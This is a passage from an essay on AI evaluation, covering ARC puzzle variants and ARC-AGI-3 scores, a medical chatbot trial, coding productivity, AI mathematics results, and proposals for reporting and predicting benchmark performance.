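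Part of the steep drop in these numbers is arithmetic. If a model passes each of five tasks 80% of the time and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). That lower figure does not by itself show a collapse in understanding.

The models did better than this calculation predicts. On the public puzzles, they passed all five tasks 7 to 19 percentage points more often than if the results had been independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others. On the new puzzles, the programming task accounted for much of the failure to pass all five. The models passed it only 6% to 25% of the time, so they couldn't have passed all five more often than that.

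The researchers tested whether the five tasks expose more failures only because they give a model more chances to slip. If so, five attempts at one task should expose as many failures as one attempt at each of the five. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every task. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the same task repeated five times.

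This is the right experiment, but its result is weak evidence. It covers one model and 20 puzzles, and without the task of making up a new pair, the figures are almost the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures would have appeared if the researchers had asked the same kind of question again. PotARCin is therefore better evidence that the models were unreliable than that they could use a rule in one way but not in another.

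Another of its results is less damning than it sounds. When a model had written a correct program but got a different task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. The researchers say that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program gives correct answers, so a wrong answer will conflict with it almost by definition. The result does show that the mistake didn't come from a wrong rule in the model's program. To judge how serious the inconsistency is, you need to know how often a model with a correct program fails the other tasks, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

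The researchers also generally used low reasoning effort to save money, which probably lowered the models' scores. They didn't run a formal study with people. They showed each new puzzle to two or three colleagues and kept it only if at least one produced the right grid. That shows the puzzle is solvable, but not how many people would pass all five tasks. Most people can't write a Python program, and many of those who can would make a mistake in at least one of the other four tasks.

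### Ten tries at the same rule

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, a larger group that included two of the PotARCin researchers, published *ConceptARC at Scale*, which introduces a test that avoids some of these problems. They built 1,600 new puzzles around the ConceptARC concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

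Qwen got 63% of the individual grids right. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids for about 1% of puzzles. It seems to have a usable rule for a fair number of puzzles and a partial one for many others, and a standard test with one grid per puzzle wouldn't distinguish the two. But there is again no comparison with people, and Qwen is far from the strongest model available.

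Mondorf and colleagues also recorded models' internal activity just after the models had read the examples, and checked whether puzzles with something in common produced similar activity. In Qwen's middle layers, two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that called for different operations in 73% of comparisons (chance is 50%). The figure barely dropped when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. It was lower, at about 65%, when they grouped puzzles by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside".

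This is evidence against the idea that such models have only surface patterns to work with. They appear to form abstractions, though these don't fully match the ones the puzzle designers intended. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the model uses this structure to find its answers.

### A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest models are now tested on a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games.

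ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score was also on the adapted setup. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

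A thirty-point gap between two scores for the same model is another case where performance doesn't match competence. The adapted setup arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, and because the organization thinks a truly general AI should be able to handle that setup.

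GPT-6 Astra's methods matter more here than its score. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order, in a compact code it made up as it went along. In the adapted setup, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This looks much more like the causal models that Mitchell and Krakauer associate with human understanding than like a collection of correlations.

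Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks so too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive and says it builds symbolic models of the world, but adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence either, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

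### Is it a double standard?

If a model gets the right grid by sorting numbers, it has solved the puzzle, and it may not matter that a person would have thought about the middle of a strip. Beger and colleagues themselves say that they don't count such rules as incorrect, only as different from the intended ones.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues make a general version of this objection in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature arguing that, by reasonable standards, AI does have it. Their main point about method, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". In their view, we judge people by what they say and do, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence adds up. They think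 demanding more of a machine is a bias.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the comments there that how an answer came about is relevant evidence. An enormous table of questions and answers could in principle pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. We infer understanding from a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them, without help from a phone. Similarly, a glance is enough to tell that an apple in a shop is real, but you would look harder if you knew that someone had been stocking convincing fakes.

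Maudlin's argument justifies a closer look at machines without specifying what to look for. Mitchell, more practically, wants to know how a system solves a problem because that helps predict how it will do on others. Claude's rule for the strip, for example, works until the cells come in a different order, and someone who knew only that Claude had got the answer right could not have predicted the failure. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models rely too heavily on the standard colour numbers in the original ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, as well.

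This is the best reply to the charge of a double standard. But if the rule matters because of where it fails, then a strange rule that never fails is as good as a human one. You can also find the failures by testing behaviour on enough varied problems, which is the kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues say should count. On this view, a model that reasons unlike a person but passes all the variants deserves as much credit as a person who passes them.

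You want the humanlike rule for its own sake in one situation, when you teach by example. A few examples never pin down a single rule, so the learner has to guess which one you have in mind. If you show an assistant three invoices that you have filed by client, and the clients happen to be in alphabetical order of city, then filing by client and filing by city both fit the examples. An assistant that shares your concepts is more likely to file the fourth invoice by client, as you meant.

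## Do high scores predict real work, and what should be reported with them?

A hospital choosing an AI system wants to know how it will handle that hospital's patients, but the published score is usually an average over thousands of other cases. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that these aggregate scores give little information about how a system will do on any particular case. Mitchell is one of the article's sixteen authors.

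Their main example is a program that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Other researchers broke the results down and found that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The 90% also depends on whose faces are in the test. In a test of only those two groups, the same program would score about 82% if half the faces were darker-skinned women and 97.5% if one in twenty were.

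Another problem is that a simple average gives every task equal weight. On BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks for language models, a task about sports would count as much as one about cause and effect. An overall score can also hide cases where people do better than the AI. One AI system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists, when it would do better to use them alongside the AI.

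Burnell and colleagues recommend four practices:

1. Break results down by the features known or suspected to affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Build benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with them.
3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item.
4. Publish information about each test item, including its labelled features, so that others can run their own analyses.

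They concede that this has drawbacks, which they would weigh against the harm a system's failure could do. Labelling items is laborious, and deciding which features matter takes expertise. Small slices of data also produce flukes. If you check fifty subgroups at the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three will look unusual by chance. Researchers can't publish some results for privacy reasons, and they worry that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next paper.

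### Two meanings of "predict"

In The Yale Review, Mitchell claims more broadly that benchmark performance "rarely predicts an AI system's actual capabilities in the real world." She gives several reasons why scores might mislead but doesn't count how often they do.

A high exam score could predict how well a model will do at work, or only that it will do better than models with lower scores. A model that gets 95% on an exam may do much worse at work and still do better there than a model that got 80%. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe evidence that rankings hold up better than score levels. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out comparisons with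 people and most comparisons between rival companies' models.

### Patients with a chatbot

Mitchell's claim has its strongest support in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had a language model to help them, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

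The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition was named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. The two groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next.

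Bean and colleagues read thirty of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In sixteen, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

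The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions matched to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. With an average of about 24 questions per scenario, that comparison is noisy and could easily miss a modest relationship. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right, a gap far too large to be noise.

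Using a second language model to play the patient didn't predict the results with real people much better either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

The exam questions measured medical knowledge, which the models clearly had, but not the ability to get the relevant facts from a patient. Examiners can usually assume a doctor has that ability because medical training covers it. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would close the gap or widen it.

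### Programmers with a coding agent

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. The economists also found that new apps had become more common overall across four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them.

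Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Once code is written quickly, these steps delay the rest of the work.

This is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because Demirer and colleagues didn't look at benchmark scores. It's often taken as evidence that AI coding ability is overstated, but a very fast human programmer with slow reviewers would have the same problem, and that wouldn't show that her programming exam was invalid.

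Some of their results count against Mitchell. Commits rose 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they also added unattended agents. The effects also tracked the timing of major model launches. Coding benchmark scores rose over the same period, so higher scores did accompany more code. But higher scores don't guarantee a gain for everyone. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced developers were 19% less productive with coding agents.

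### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who warn that if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people may wrongly conclude that it reasons like an expert mathematician. The scholars say expert mathematics also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking).

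Models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in mid-2025. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. That summer, researchers at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%.

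The full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

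The warning was still reasonable when Mitchell quoted it. The proof came more than a year after the Olympiad results, and Claude didn't find it alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. But taking the Olympiad results as a sign that AI would soon do research mathematics would have led to much better forecasts than dismissing them.

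### Why mathematics went differently

One difference is that a proof can be checked. A mathematician can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works, so a breakthrough shows what a model can do at its best, but a patient depends on what it typically does. The participants in the medical trial had no reliable way of telling good advice from bad, and in real life a wrong choice about a brain haemorrhage could be fatal. Software is somewhere in between, because tests can show that a program runs but somebody still has to judge whether it's worth releasing.

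But checking can't be the whole explanation. When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, even though nobody was checking their answers. The scenarios contained all the information needed, as an exam question or a mathematical conjecture does. When participants used the models, much of that information was lost. This suggests that exam scores predict real performance better when someone has already turned the task into a well-posed question, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

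High scores don't predict good performance on every task. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

So "rarely" is too strong as a general rule. It fits chatbots that give the public health advice, but it fits mathematics badly and is hard to assess for software from this evidence.

### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell wants researchers to test AI systems with methods psychologists developed to study babies and animals. She set out six principles in her December 2025 NeurIPS lecture, and AI Magazine published them in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*.

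1. Be aware of your own anthropomorphism. Mitchell shows photos of a smiling baby, a smiling monkey and a smiling robot. The monkey is terrified.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.
3. Vary the test items to check robustness.
4. Be curious about how a system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Some small language models give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but do badly when asked to judge which sentences are grammatical.
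6. Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

Mitchell's sixth principle is that if a model scores 88%, you should look at the 12% it got wrong. Researchers who did this with GPT-4 found that it made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Outsiders can do this only if researchers report item-by-item results, as Burnell and colleagues asked them to in 2023.

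The principles are good advice for someone investigating one ability, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how likely a model is to get its next case right.

### Rating the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address that problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Nature published a version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

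The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 to "5 or more". One scale rates how unusual the question is, to help account for contamination. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

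Suppose a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. In practice, the researchers trained a statistical program on each model's past results to turn the ratings into a probability of success.

They paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and scored the forecasts by how often they gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the forecast, because that gives every question the same chance. Across 15 models, the forecasts scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The forecasts for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, scored 0.71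 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature version, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models including GPT-4o would succeed. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o got 71% of the preprint's questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues agree with Mitchell that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. For example, questions from a civil service exam that was supposed to test logical reasoning also depended heavily on several other abilities. But their forecasts show that if you know what each question requires, benchmark results can predict a fair amount about success on other benchmark questions. Nobody has shown that the method would have anticipated the failures in the medical trial.

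### Comparing systems with people

Ryan Burnell, the first author of the 2023 *Science* article, later worked at Google DeepMind on a framework for assessing progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with private questions in several formats and having an outside group audit the results.

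A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system beats on each faculty. An average would hide differences between faculties, such as a system scoring in the 99th percentile for reasoning but below the median for attention.

Mitchell asks for much of this. The private questions deal with contamination, the different formats test robustness, and the human sample provides the comparison that many AI studies lack. However, the framework omits her fourth principle by design. It measures what a system can do but not how, so a model that solved grid puzzles by sorting colour numbers would get full credit.

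The DeepMind researchers also say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the job it will do, which is close to what Bean and colleagues recommend for medicine. So far the framework is mostly a plan. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

### Giving up human tests

Sühr and colleagues would go much further and stop using tests made for people on AI systems. They point out that if a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm read zero, you wouldn't conclude that the robot was dead.

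Their central idea is measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the answers, ξ is the trait, y is its level, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Suppose a person and a model are equally good at legal reasoning, but the model does better on the bar exam because it has memorised more law. The condition then fails, and equal scores no longer mean equal ability. This is Mitchell's argument about human exams in a form that researchers can test.

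One way to test it is to model the answer to each question i as

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>.

Here λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, α<sub>i</sub> is a constant and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. You estimate these numbers separately for people and for models, and if they differ significantly, the test doesn't work the same way for both.

Comparing average scores can't show whether a program is responding to what the questions ask. A personality questionnaire might ask whether you are talkative and whether you are quiet, with the second item scored in reverse. A program that answers "4 out of 5" to everything, whatever the question, gets a 4 and a 2. Its average of 3 is about what a typical person gets.

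Sühr and colleagues want tests built around the ways AI systems actually differ from each other, which may have no human equivalent. Calibrating a test requires a sample from a population, and they admit it isn't yet clear what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

Mitchell agrees that tests made for people rest on hidden assumptions, but she still uses such tests. In most of her own experiments, she alters puzzles designed for people and compares how models and people do on the new versions. It is hard to decide whether a system can take over part of a person's job without some comparison of this kind.

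### Who publishes item-by-item results?

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues reported that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully published their evaluation results. That figure comes from a 2018 analysis, so it predates today's language models.

Some groups now publish more than accuracy scores. The 2023 article praises the developers of HELM, a large language-model benchmark, for releasing every model's result on every item. Zhou and colleagues have put their ratings of benchmark questions online, and Lewis and Mitchell released the data from their analogy experiments. But Mitchell wrote after her 2025 lecture that almost all studies of benchmark performance still report only accuracy. She also writes in The Yale Review that companies launching a model usually feature the benchmarks on which it beats its competitors. These are her impressions, not a new count, but they suggest that full reporting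 is still unusual.

Researchers now also have a better reason than embarrassment to withhold test questions, because published ones can end up in training data. The DeepMind framework therefore calls for private questions, while the 2023 guidelines say researchers should publish information about each test item. A partial compromise would be to publish whether the system got each item right, along with ratings of what the item demands, and share the questions only with an independent auditor. That would be enough for the kind of forecasting that Zhou and colleagues do, but not for Mitchell's error analysis, because right and wrong marks don't show how a model reached its answer, for example by sorting colour numbers.
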